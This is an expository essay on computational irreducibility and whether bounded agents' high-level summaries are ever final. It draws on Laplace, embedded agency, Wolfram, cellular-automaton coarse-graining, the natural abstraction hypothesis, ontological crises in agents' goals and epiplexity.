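# Computational irreducibility and whether the high-level concepts of bounded agents are ever final

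## Why an agent inside the world must use summaries, and what it would mean for them never to be final

Physicists can describe the gas in a jar by giving the position and velocity of every molecule, but they usually give its temperature and pressure instead. A complete description at the finest level is a *microstate*. A rule that gives many microstates the same label, discarding the differences between them, is a *macro-level summary* or *coarse-graining*. Nearly all the concepts people live by, such as storms, species and prices, are summaries of this kind, and how durable they are is an open question. On one view, they will always be provisional, because an agent will keep finding better ways to group microstates as it grows more capable, takes on other purposes or gathers more data. On a rival view, some summaries are so efficient that every capable agent would arrive at them and keep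 them.

The dispute remains even if we assume *settled physics*, meaning that people know the basic laws and will never have to revise them. The case for endless revision then relies on *computational irreducibility*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's 1980s term for processes whose outcome nobody can find much faster than by running them step by step. Irreducibility supports part of that case, but a smaller part than one might expect.

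### From Laplace's intelligence to a predictor inside the world

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every particle, and could analyse all of it. It would know the future as well as the past. The passage, which became the standard picture of a clockwork universe, comes from an essay on probability. *Living Together* (2017) describes the intelligence as a straw man, used to show that people, who lack its powers, need probability to deal with their ignorance. The same paper says the intelligence would need three things: a model of how the world works, data on the world's present state, and enough computation to predict the future from them. Settled physics supplies the model but not the data or the computation.

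Laplace's intelligence also seems to observe the world from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when theories of rational choice leave out the fact that agents are physical things. It uses two characters to contrast an agent outside its environment with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect, so she must be smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. An agent in Emmy's position is an *embedded agent*.

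A predictor inside the world faces limits that do not depend on its size. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved limits on prediction that hold whatever the laws of physics are, including in a classical universe without chaos. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a short version of the argument. Suppose someone asks the predictor a yes-or-no question some time before noon. Let V′ be the set of all noon states of the universe that follow from its answering "yes", and let the question be whether the universe will be outside V′ at noon. If the predictor answers "yes", the universe ends up inside V′, so the answer is wrong. If it answers "no", the universe ends up outside V′, provided that different earlier states lead to different noon states, so the answer is wrong again. Adding a second predictor to handle the question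 the first gets wrong does not help, because the two together form a larger predictor with its own question that it cannot answer correctly. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) applies the same idea to a physical device that receives a prediction of its behaviour and does the opposite.

These results show that every embedded predictor fails on some question, but the question that the proof constructs is about the predictor's own output. They don't show whether an agent needs summaries for gases or storms. A cruder argument, based on size alone, gives better support for that need.

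### Counting memory

A world of ten bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 microstates. An agent built from three of those bits has 2³ = 8 states, and anything it knows about the world must be encoded in which of those states it is in. So it can distinguish at most eight classes of microstates, with an average of 1,024 / 8 = 128 microstates in each. If the agent has *k* of the world's *N* bits, the average class holds 2^(N−k) microstates. In the ten-bit world, that is 32 for a five-bit agent and 2 for a nine-bit agent. More memory makes the classes smaller, but their average size reaches one only when the agent is the whole world.

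The count shows that the agent must use some summary, but not which one. The agent might give seven microstates a label each and lump the remaining 1,017 together under the eighth. There are 8^1,024 ways to assign the labels, a number with 925 digits, and all of them stay within the limit.

Limited data also push an agent toward summaries. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, treats an agent as a system with limited memory, computing and sensory bandwidth, and points out that an agent working from raw observations would hardly ever see the same thing twice. If it makes *T* observations, each drawn from |X| equally likely possibilities, the chance of any repeat is about 1 − exp(−T²/2|X|). A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible images, so the chance of a repeat among a million snapshots is about 4 in 10¹⁹. Real scenes are far from equally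 likely, so this figure understates how often they would repeat. Still, to learn what usually follows a situation, an agent needs that situation to recur, which happens only if the agent ignores most of the detail.

### The escape through a short law, and what it costs

The memory count assumes that the agent must store the present microstate outright, but it might not have to. If the basic law is short and the world began in a simple state, the agent could store the law, the starting state and the date, and work out the rest. The relevant measure is *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, which Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) review in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. A very short program can print a thousand repetitions of "01", but fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, so the agent can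 save memory this way only if the starting state was special. The actual universe may well have had such a starting state, and counting alone cannot rule it out.

Counting leaves out the running time. The physicist Charles Bennett called the time that a universal computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program the string's *logical depth*, and a very short program can take a very long time to run. An agent can also choose to use less memory and more time. Suppose the world is a row of cells, each of which takes its next value from itself and its two neighbours, and the agent wants to know the value of one cell 20 steps ahead. If it has enough memory to store whole rows, it needs 400 cell updates. If it doesn't, it can work backwards, finding the three cells that determine the target, then the three that determine each of those, and keeping only one branch in memory at a time.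 This takes about 1.7 billion updates.

Computational irreducibility makes the waiting unavoidable. A process is computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome much more quickly than running it step by step. Wolfram's contrasting example in *A New Kind of Science* is an idealised planet, whose position at any date can be calculated from a formula without tracing the orbit. Wolfram also shows simple grid systems whose state after a million steps can be worked out in only 20 steps, because the shortcut operates on the 20 binary digits of 1,000,000.

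*Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) argues that a shortcut requires a predictor whose computations are more sophisticated than the system's own. But computers are themselves physical systems, and many other physical systems can carry out any computation a computer can, so the predictor has no such advantage over them. In a world of a billion cells, an embedded agent that can update a thousand cells per tick of the world's clock needs a million ticks to compute a single tick. *Brute-force simulation*, computing every step of the basic rule, therefore leaves the agent further behind with each tick. Laplace's intelligence would not have this problem, because it is outside the world and can take as long as it needs.

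The definition includes the word "much" because anyone can speed up a process by a constant factor, for instance with a rule that does several steps at once, and that doesn't count as a shortcut. The definition also can't require a predictor to pass through exactly the states of the original process. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, a program could pass through slightly different states and correct the last one at the end without gaining anything. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, gives their definition. A function f(n), such as the state of a system after *n* steps, is irreducible if every program that computes it must compute close approximations of f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), where "close" means that a further program can turn the approximation into the true value in roughly 1/*n* of the time the whole computation takes. The definition covers all *n* together because, for any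 single *n*, the fastest program simply prints the answer. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) treats irreducibility as a matter of degree, measured by how far the complexity of a long computation departs from the sum of the complexities of its parts. No one has yet proved that any function fully meets Zwirn's definition.

### The thesis, premise by premise

The claim that high-level concepts are never final, in its most careful form, runs like this:

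1. The basic laws are fixed, and the agent knows them.
2. The agent is part of the world, smaller than it, and limited in memory, computing time and data.
3. Many of the processes that matter to the agent are computationally irreducible, so it cannot make up for its small size with a clever calculation.
4. Therefore the agent must predict and act through summaries that discard detail.
5. Which summary serves an agent best depends on its capability, its purposes and its data.
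6. Capability, purposes and data go on changing without end.
7. Therefore the best summary goes on changing too, and no set of high-level concepts is final.

The argument is reasonably strong up to step 4. Premise 3 is a conjecture about physical systems, which Wolfram suggested in 1985, but if the world has no simple starting state, the agent's limited memory is enough to establish step 4 without that premise.

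Irreducibility supports the argument only as far as the claim that agents need summaries. In a large world, the rule could scramble every bit irreducibly except one, which it flips at each tick, and everything any agent cares about could depend on that one bit. Every agent there would need a summary, and they would all pick the same one and keep it however large they grew. Premises 1 to 3 would hold, but the conclusion would be false because premise 5 fails. Anyone who wants the conclusion therefore has to defend premise 5 separately.

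Wolfram comes close to asserting that concepts are never final. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, an essay on minds larger than human ones, he argues that an irreducible system must contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that a mind can exploit to jump ahead. Concepts correspond to such pockets. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, a larger brain could hold more, and since the supply never runs out, no stock of concepts is ever complete. If this is right, there will always be more concepts to add, but an agent could keep adding them forever without giving up "rock". Wolfram's essay *Observer Theory* even supports the opposite view. There he claims to derive the core laws of twentieth-century physics from two features of human observers, their limited computing power and their belief that they persist through time. If the derivation works,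 every observer with those two features gets the same high-level laws, and becoming smarter within those limits would not overturn them.

### Four ways a summary can change

Adding a concept is different from moving a boundary, and some notation helps distinguish them. A summary can be written as a function *f* that gives each microstate a label. Another summary *g* *refines* *f* if any two microstates with the same *g*-label also have the same *f*-label, which means *f* can be computed from *g*. Suppose an agent in the ten-bit world starts with the summary "the value of the first bit".

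- *Re-estimation*: the agent learns that the first bit is now 0 where it had thought 1. The value it assigns has changed, and the variable has not.
- *Refinement*: the agent switches to "the values of the first two bits". It can still read off the old label by ignoring the second bit.
- *Re-carving*: the agent switches to "whether the number of 1s is odd". The microstates 1000000000 and 0100000000 now share a label, though the old summary kept them apart, so nobody can recover the old label from the new one.
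- *Retirement*: the agent stops using the summary, whether or not it could still compute it. An agent that merges two labels into one has retired a distinction without moving any boundary.

Only re-carving creates a problem for the old concept itself. After a refinement, the agent can still say everything it used to say, and after a retirement it may still be able to.

An agent with spare memory never *has* to re-carve. It can keep *f*, add *g*, and use the pair (*f*, *g*) as its new summary, which refines both. Re-carving becomes worth considering when memory, time or data are so scarce that keeping the old boundaries interferes with using better ones. Greater capability eases that scarcity, so a more powerful agent might re-carve less than a weak one. But the definitions equally allow it to find new boundaries so much better that the old ones are no longer worth storing.

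### Three strengths of "never final"

People who say that concepts are never final may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

The weakest claim is that no agent can *certify* its summaries as final. The main reason, given in Wolfram's 1985 paper, is that no general procedure can find the simplest model of a given body of data when the models are richer than a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. An agent may therefore have the best possible summary and be unable to prove it. This claim is well supported but mild, since it is compatible with every agent settling on the same concepts and keeping them forever.

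A stronger claim is that, for any summary, some change of circumstances would make it worth switching to a different one. This is nearly trivial if any purpose is allowed. Suppose the three-bit agent records three of the bits outside it, which uses all eight of its labels. If its purpose changes so that a fourth bit matters more than one of those three, it has to drop one bit to make room, and it can no longer recover the old summary. The claim becomes interesting only when it is limited to purposes, resource limits and data that agents might plausibly come to have, and that version needs evidence case by case.

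The strongest claim is a forecast that *real agents will in fact re-carve without end*. For this to happen, the right sort of change must keep occurring, and the benefit of new boundaries must outweigh the effort of relearning everything built on the old ones. An agent that stops growing, or whose purposes stay the same, might re-carve only a few times. Zwirn observes that minds far more powerful than human ones would still run into limits of their own as long as their capacities were finite. This establishes an endless need for summaries (step 4), but it doesn't support the forecast that agents will keep re-carving.

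The strongest claim implies the certification claim, because nobody can validly certify as final a summary that will be replaced. The converse does not hold, though loose arguments on this subject often move from a proof that certainty is impossible to the conclusion that change is inevitable.

### The rival hypothesis, and why an agent with goals should care

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, has the same starting point but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* asks whether there is a best way for agents to simplify, given that they are smaller than their environment and need a simpler model of it. The proposed answer depends on which information reaches an agent from a distance. Information about the motion of individual atoms in a door is lost before it reaches a person sitting across the room. The person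 receives only the information that vast numbers of those atoms carry in common: the door's shape, its material, and whether it is open. Any agent in the same chair would have only that information, so the efficient summaries are facts about the world more than about the agent, and there are few good ones. (Wentworth and a co-author have since proved a theorem about when an old concept must survive in a new model.) The essay concedes that somebody who examines the door with an electron microscope will need other summaries, and that a taxi driver on the way to the house has no use for the door at all. Under the hypothesis, then, an agent must still summarise, and premise 5 holds in a limited form, with scale and task selecting from a small, fixed set of summaries. The thesis requires that no such set exist, or at least that it be endless.

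The difference matters in practice for an agent with goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers stated its goal in the terms of its first model of the world, its *ontology*. For example, the goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. This is an *ontological crisis*, which the agent must resolve before it can plan. De Blanc proposes finding a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that a function *U* that scores old states can score a new state *s* as *U*(φ(*s*)). He chooses φ, along with a map in the other direction, so that the two models' behaviour and sensory predictions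 match as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four places and discovers that the corridor has five. The best of ten runs of his search mapped the new right-hand end to the old one with near certainty, so the goal carried over intact. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies.

In the middle of the corridor, the search matched the third of the five places to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third place with probability 0.496. Had the goal been to stand in the old second place, the agent would have scored the new middle place at about one half, because the old boundaries did not fit there. When a new summary refines the old one, φ is an ordinary function and every goal keeps its meaning. If the new summary instead re-carves the world by moving the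 boundaries, φ gives only probabilities, and the agent has to guess whether it has met the goal. Settled physics would not solve this problem. The programmers could in principle state the goal in microstates, which would never need revising, but an agent smaller than its world could not tell which microstate it was in.

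## Cellular automata: exact rules and the summaries found in them

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each holding one of a few values, and a fixed rule updates all of them at every tick. In the *elementary* cellular automata, the simplest family worth studying, the grid is a single row of cells holding 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is the physics of this world and nobody will ever revise it, so if an agent changes its summary of the world, the reason has to lie in the agent.

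### How a number encodes a rule

A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight patterns that a cell and its two neighbours can form, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is named after the number its outputs form when read in binary, from the output for 111 down to the output for 000.

| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
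| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by how their behaviour looks. Class 1 rules, such as Rule 128, settle into a steady state, and class 2 rules make repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules, such as Rules 30 and 146, look random. In class 4, which includes Rule 110, small structures travel across a regular background and collide.

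### What is proved about Rule 110, and what is only conjectured about Rule 30

Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook 2009) explains Cook's earlier proof of this, which encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the starting row. The encoding consists of a central pattern with one repeating pattern to its left and another to its right. Applying the rule repeatedly then simulates the machine. Some questions about Rule 110's long-run behavior are therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Such an algorithm could also determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the *halting problem*), which Alan Turing proved impossible.

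That leaves open how hard it is to predict a limited number of steps. Cook's original construction seemed to need exponentially many steps to simulate a machine. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) showed that a polynomial number is enough, and therefore that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by some power of the input's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it. So if many processors working in parallel could predict *t* steps in a time that grows only like a power of log *t*, every problem in P would have a similarly fast parallel method. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists for Rule 110, but nobody has proved it.

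Neary and Woods's theorem does not rule out every shortcut for predicting Rule 110. Direct simulation takes about *t*² cell updates, or *t* rounds if every cell has its own processor. A method that needed only *t*^1.5 updates, or √*t* parallel rounds, would be a real shortcut and would not contradict the theorem. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata designed to take *n*² or *n*³ steps to do what a Turing machine does in *n*, and predicting them is still P-complete. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore claims more than the theorem proves when it infers from universality that finding a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. Universality is also a poor guide to short-run difficulty. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) gives an automaton that is as hard as possible to predict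 in the short run although its long-run behavior is decidable, and (under a standard conjecture) universal automata that cannot compute efficiently.

Rule 110 is provably universal and probably hard to speed up by much, but nobody has shown that it meets a strict definition of irreducibility such as Zwirn's. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal, and its irreducibility remains a conjecture supported by Wolfram's numerical experiments.

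### Grouping cells into blocks

In 2004 the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld asked, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, whether such rules might still be predictable for someone who wants only coarse information. They gave a fuller account in 2006, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. Their method has four steps.

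1. Cut the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. Choose a labelling *P* that gives each block one label, with fewer labels than there are block patterns, so that some detail disappears.
3. Take every possible trio of neighbouring blocks and run the micro-rule *f* for *N* ticks. The 3*N* cells of the trio are exactly enough to fix the middle block at the end.
4. Check that whenever two trios carry the same three labels, their middle blocks end up with the same label.

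If the check succeeds, the labels obey a rule *g* of their own, and for every starting row *a*

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).

Israeli and Goldenfeld require that running the world for *N* ticks and then labelling give exactly the same result as labelling first and taking one macro-step. They discard any labelling that fails this test for a single pair of trios.

Rule 128 is easy to work out by hand. A cell is 1 at the next tick only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. We can group the cells into blocks of two and label a block 1 only if both its cells are 1. Three adjacent blocks then contain six cells, a b c d e f, with c and d in the middle block. After one tick, c is 1 only if b, c and d were all 1. After two ticks, c is 1 only if a, b, c, d and e all started as 1, and d is 1 only if b, c, d, e and f did. The middle block is therefore labelled 1 after two ticks exactly when all three blocks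 were labelled 1 at the start, so the macro-rule is also Rule 128.

Under most labellings, the current labels don't determine the later ones. Suppose a block is labelled 1 if *at least one* of its cells is 1, and 0 otherwise. The trios 11 11 10 and 10 10 10 both get the labels 1, 1, 1. Two ticks later, the middle block is 10 in the first trio and 00 in the second, so its label is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. An agent can choose any labelling, but whether the labels follow a law depends on the automaton's rule.

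### A random-looking rule with a simple summary

Rule 146 belongs to class 3, and its rows look like noise. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the rows into blocks of three cells, labelled each block 1 if all three cells were 1 and 0 otherwise, and found that the labels follow Rule 128.

This works because Rule 146 can produce a run of three or more 1s only from an unbroken run of 1s that is two cells longer. The rule outputs a 1 only from the patterns 111, 100 and 001. The patterns above two neighbouring cells overlap, so 100 can be followed by 001, which makes two 1s in a row, but no pattern that can follow 001 gives a third. For the middle block to be 111 after three ticks, all nine cells of the trio must therefore have been 1 at the start, which is Rule 128 in terms of the labels. Blocks of two are too small for this, because 11 can also come from 1001. After two ticks, the trio 00 11 00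 leads to a middle block of 11 and the trio 00 11 01 to one of 10, although both started with the labels 0, 1, 0.

This macro-law gives a shortcut. A solid patch of 3,000 ones loses one cell at each end per tick and vanishes after 1,500 ticks, whatever surrounds it. But the law leaves out almost everything that happens in a typical row. If the starting cells are random, one block in 8 has the label 1. After one macro-step the share is one in 512, and after two it is one in 32,768. After that, nearly all the labels are 0, even though the underlying cells keep producing noise.

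Israeli and Goldenfeld call a difference between two block patterns *relevant* if it affects how the automaton later evolves, and *irrelevant* otherwise. The 146-to-128 summary discards relevant detail. Changing a few cells inside blocks labelled 0 can alter the row's future over an ever-widening region while every label stays the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a summary of Rule 146 that discards only irrelevant detail. It uses blocks of six cells, with 62 labels for the 64 possible patterns, and preserves all of the long-run behaviour, so it is as complex as the original.

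### How many rules have summaries, and what the summaries are worth

Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one exact summary for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They found none for the other sixteen, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants made by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. For summaries that use only the labels 0 and 1, they tried every labelling of blocks of up to four cells. This meant 65,534 labellings for blocks of four, and blocks of five would have required more than four billion. A second search covered summaries with more labels. It started by merging two block patterns and then merged any others that consistency required.

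The figure of 240 overstates the method's success because it includes summaries that are nearly worthless. Rule 110 provides an example. Label a block of five cells 1 if it reads 01010, and 0 otherwise. The macro-law is then Rule 0, under which everything becomes 0 after one step. It holds because Rule 110 can never produce 01010. The only parent of the pattern 010 is 11100, and 01010 contains 010 twice, sharing the middle 0. The three cells above that 0 would have to read 100 for the first copy and 111 for the second. The law therefore predicts only that 01010 will never be produced. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) cites Rule 110 as a case in which coarse-graining turned an irreducible system into a much simpler, predictable one. This is true of the labels but misleading about what they can predict. Israeli and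 Goldenfeld call the result trivial. Their other summaries of Rule 110 merge only irrelevant detail. With blocks of twelve cells, they removed 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns, and what remained was as complex as before.

Rule 184 has a much more useful summary. It is a toy model of traffic in which a 1 is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. With blocks of two, the labels "empty", "half full" and "full" follow an exact law of their own and still show jams, open road and free-flowing traffic, so a driver could use them. For larger blocks, density alone is not enough, because blocks with equally many cars can behave differently. By Israeli and Goldenfeld's empirical formula, blocks of four need six labels, one more than the five possible densities.

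They also found a less trivial summary of a universal automaton, Albert and Culik's 14-state automaton, whose design leaves some entries of the rule table open. They filled those entries so that the cell keeps its current state. With blocks of two cells, four labels distinguish three kinds of persistent structure. The macro-law is only that every label stays the same, which is roughly what people know about rocks.

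It is unknown whether the sixteen resistant rules have summaries at larger block sizes. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they found none only because they lacked computing power. Part of their evidence is that, as blocks grow, nearly every randomly chosen automaton has some block pattern it can never produce, and a missing pattern always yields a summary of the Rule 0 type. That evidence doesn't apply to the sixteen, because they can produce every pattern. Under Rule 30, a cell's new value is its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. For any target row, one can choose the last two cells of the preceding row freely and work out the rest from right to left, so every pattern can be produced. The same argument (in mirror image for two of them) works for Rules 45, 106 and 154. Israeli and Goldenfeld's other experiment, on random rule tables with labellings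 that split the patterns evenly, doesn't depend on missing patterns, and it gives their suspicion some support.

### One rule, several summaries

Israeli and Goldenfeld often found several labellings that worked for a given block size. They conclude that the choice of a macro-level description is partly objective and partly subjective, because the system determines the list of valid summaries and the observer chooses from it. Such lists can be built very differently, as two of their rules show.

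In Rule 146, the all-ones label works for any block size from three upwards. An agent that uses blocks of six and then gains memory can switch to blocks of three and still compute its old labels, so the change is a refinement. A switch from blocks of three to blocks of four is technically a re-carving, because the block boundaries no longer line up. The concept of a solid patch survives both changes. The list of where all runs of three or more 1s begin and end has an exact law, and the agent can compute all these block labels from that list alone. An agent with enough memory would arrive at the list and have no reason to replace it except with a finer summary.

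Rule 105 makes a cell 1 when an even number of the three cells it depends on are 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of two, labelled a block 1 if its cells were equal, and obtained Rule 150, which makes a cell 1 when that number is odd. Other labels work too. After two ticks of Rule 105, a block's first cell is 1 exactly when an odd number of the first cells in that block and its two neighbours were 1, and the same holds for second cells. So three summaries ("first cell", "second cell" and "equal or not") obey Rule 150, each using one bit per block. None of them can be computed from another, but any two together determine the full microstate. An agent with room for only one bit per block must choose one, and it can't choose by the simplicity or accuracy of the laws, which are the same for all three. It can keep its summary forever if its purpose stays the same, but it has to switch if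 its purpose changes from tracking first cells to tracking equality.

Later discoveries in either world can't refute a summary that passed the test. The equation P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)) covers every starting row and all future time, and an agent can verify it by checking finitely many trios. An agent with more computing power may find further summaries, but it would drop a valid one only to free memory for something else.

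### Whether the supply of summaries is endless

Rule 110 gives some concrete support to Wolfram's claim that there are always more pockets of reducibility to find. At every block size they examined, Israeli and Goldenfeld found new patterns that the rule can never produce and that did not simply contain shorter forbidden patterns. An agent can therefore delete the impossible cases from its table of what each trio of blocks leads to. With blocks of 21 cells, only about 3 per cent of the table remains. This speeds up prediction by a constant factor at each scale but does not make the rule decidable. Wolfram calls this kind of saving "superficial reducibility".

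New pockets don't overturn old ones, though. The pattern 01010 is still impossible after the agent has learned about the forbidden patterns of length 13. An infinite number of pockets would support the claim that some change of circumstances would make a switch worthwhile only if new pockets were valuable enough to displace old ones from a limited memory, and the later ones could all be as useless as the Rule 0 law. Rule 105 supports the claim with only three summaries and a change of purpose.

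### Macro-level facts that no calculation reaches

Even a fixed and well-chosen macro-level variable may have a value that nobody can derive from the micro-laws. Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues proved this in *More Really is Different* (2008) for the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet. Each site of the lattice holds a spin of 0 or 1 and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. They considered the lowest-energy state of infinite two-dimensional lattices built by repeating one finite block of interactions.

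Their proof builds a cellular automaton into the magnet. They design small blocks of spins whose lowest-energy state carries out a logical operation, with the input on one edge and the output on the opposite edge. When the blocks are tiled together, successive layers of the lattice reproduce successive ticks of the automaton, and a magnetic field along the first layer sets the starting row. They then add "magnifier" blocks, which fill up with 1s or 0s according to the value of a cell in the automaton. With these blocks added, the magnetisation of the whole lattice (the share of spins that are 1) determines the share of the automaton's cells that are 1, averaged over all time. For a universal automaton, that share can depend on the outcome of a computation, so an algorithm that computed the magnetisation of every such lattice would solve undecidable problems. Similar constructions cover correlations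 between distant spins and most other quantities that physicists average over a lattice.

The result concerns the whole class of lattices, and physicists can solve many individual lattices in it. Gu and colleagues add that for at least one specific lattice, no proof of the correct value exists, and the best anyone can do is adopt a value as an axiom, based on experiments or finite simulations. This supports the claim that an agent cannot certify its macro-level knowledge as final. It gives no reason to revise the *concept* of magnetisation, whose definition stays the same even if an agent later changes its estimate of the value.

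The proof also requires an infinite lattice. Gu and colleagues accept that finite systems are computable, but argue that physicists can't understand even finite magnets without concepts such as phase transitions, which are exact only in the infinite limit. This is a good reason to study infinite lattices, but it doesn't extend the undecidability result to finite magnets.

*From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* (July 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, claims a barrier for finite systems too. Its main theorem is that no algorithm, given the micro-rule, the data and a limit on complexity, always finds the coarse-graining that narrows down the data most. The printed proof considers random data, for which no good summary exists, so the argument relies mostly on an older theorem by Vereshchagin and Vitányi that the best trade-off between a model's length and its fit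 is uncomputable. If the claim holds, it is again about certification, close to the claim Wolfram made in 1985. It also concerns the best summary without any limit on running time. In an elementary automaton, an agent can find the best summary for blocks of four by exhaustive search and know that it has done so, but it cannot finish a search through all block sizes.

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) has the result closest to the question of changing concepts. It examines whether an agent can know in advance which variables it will need. The model world has an infinite row of hidden bits that never change, one visible bit, and a pointer. At each tick, the pointer either selects a hidden bit and copies it to the visible one, or selects none and the visible bit becomes 0. To predict the visible bit for the next two ticks, an agent needs only that bit's present value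 and the hidden bits about to be selected.

In one version, the pointer moves along the row in order. The agent needs bits 1 and 2, then bits 2 and 3, then bits 3 and 4, and so on forever, but the whole schedule can be known in advance. In the other version, the pointer runs every possible computer program in rotation and selects bit *n* when program *n* stops. The agent can still list every variable it might need, but no algorithm can determine for every variable whether the agent will need it, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

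In both worlds, the best summary seems to keep changing or may always change again, as the thesis claims, but how often it changes depends partly on how the agent words it. In the first version, an agent with room for two hidden bits changes its summary at every tick if it describes the summary as "bits 1 and 2" and then as "bits 2 and 3". If it describes the summary as "the next two bits the pointer will select", it never changes anything. The same description works in the second version, because the agent can compute the pointer's next few moves even though it cannot foresee all of them. In a finite world, the pointer must also eventually repeat itself, so a long enough search would determine which bits ever matter. Palessandro points out that such a search may need more time, memory or energy than anyone has.

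## Predictors with different computing budgets in the same simple world

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for summaries that obey exact laws, but a summary that is usually right may still be useful to a predictor that is short of time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measured how such predictors differ when they have different computing budgets in the same world. Their measure, *epiplexity* (from "epistemic complexity"), is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing time can extract from data.

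### Structure and noise at a given budget

The measure comes from the theory of compression. To send someone a body of data, one can send a program that gives every possible outcome a probability, and then the extra bits that the receiver needs to pick out the actual outcome. An outcome with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) extra bits. A better program leaves fewer extra bits to send, but it is usually longer. Finzi and colleagues take the program P* that minimises the total among all programs that run within a time limit *T*:

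P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

X is the data, |P| is the program's length in bits, and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of the winning program. The *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X) is the value of the second term for that program, which measures how much of the data stays unpredictable at this budget.

Suppose that three programs can predict the same 10,000 bits (the numbers are only for illustration).

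| Program | Running time | Length | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin flip | 1 second | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |
| Use a catalogue of recurring patterns | 1 minute | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Run the basic rule | 1 hour | 200 | 0 | 200 |

An observer with one second has to use the first program, so the epiplexity is 20 bits. With a minute it is 5,000 bits, and with an hour it is 200 bits. The epiplexity can therefore rise and then fall as the budget grows, but the total never rises, because a larger budget still allows every program that a smaller one did.

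How much of the data counts as noise also depends on the observer. A *pseudorandom generator* is a short program that expands a seed of *k* bits into *n* bits that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin flips. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed and would find only *k* bits of information in the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, nearly all *n* bits count as entropy and the epiplexity stays close to a constant. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Under a similar assumption, they prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows without limit as the data get longer. But they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, so the evidence for rich structure has to come from experiments.

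### Reading the measure off a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. They estimate a network's length as the number of bits someone would need to reproduce its training. Counting its stored weights would exaggerate the length, since a large network trained on very little data has many weights but has learned little.

The simpler of their two methods gives an untrained network one example at a time. Before the network trains on example Z_i, the experimenter notes how many bits the network in its current state, P_i, would need to encode that example. At the end, the experimenter subtracts the bits that the finished network, P_M, would need for the same examples:

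|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)]

This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.2 bits per token (a token is one unit of data, such as a cell) over ten million tokens, the area would be 4 million bits. Pure noise gives almost no area because the loss never falls, and a trivial pattern gives little because the loss falls immediately.

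Finzi and colleagues say that this method is not rigorous, and they also use a stricter one. A teacher network generates examples, and a student network trains on them. Reproducing the student requires only enough information at each step to correct for the difference between its predictions and the teacher's. The total amount of this information is the student's length. The simpler method typically gives figures several times larger, but the two methods mostly give the same ranking of which data contain more structure.

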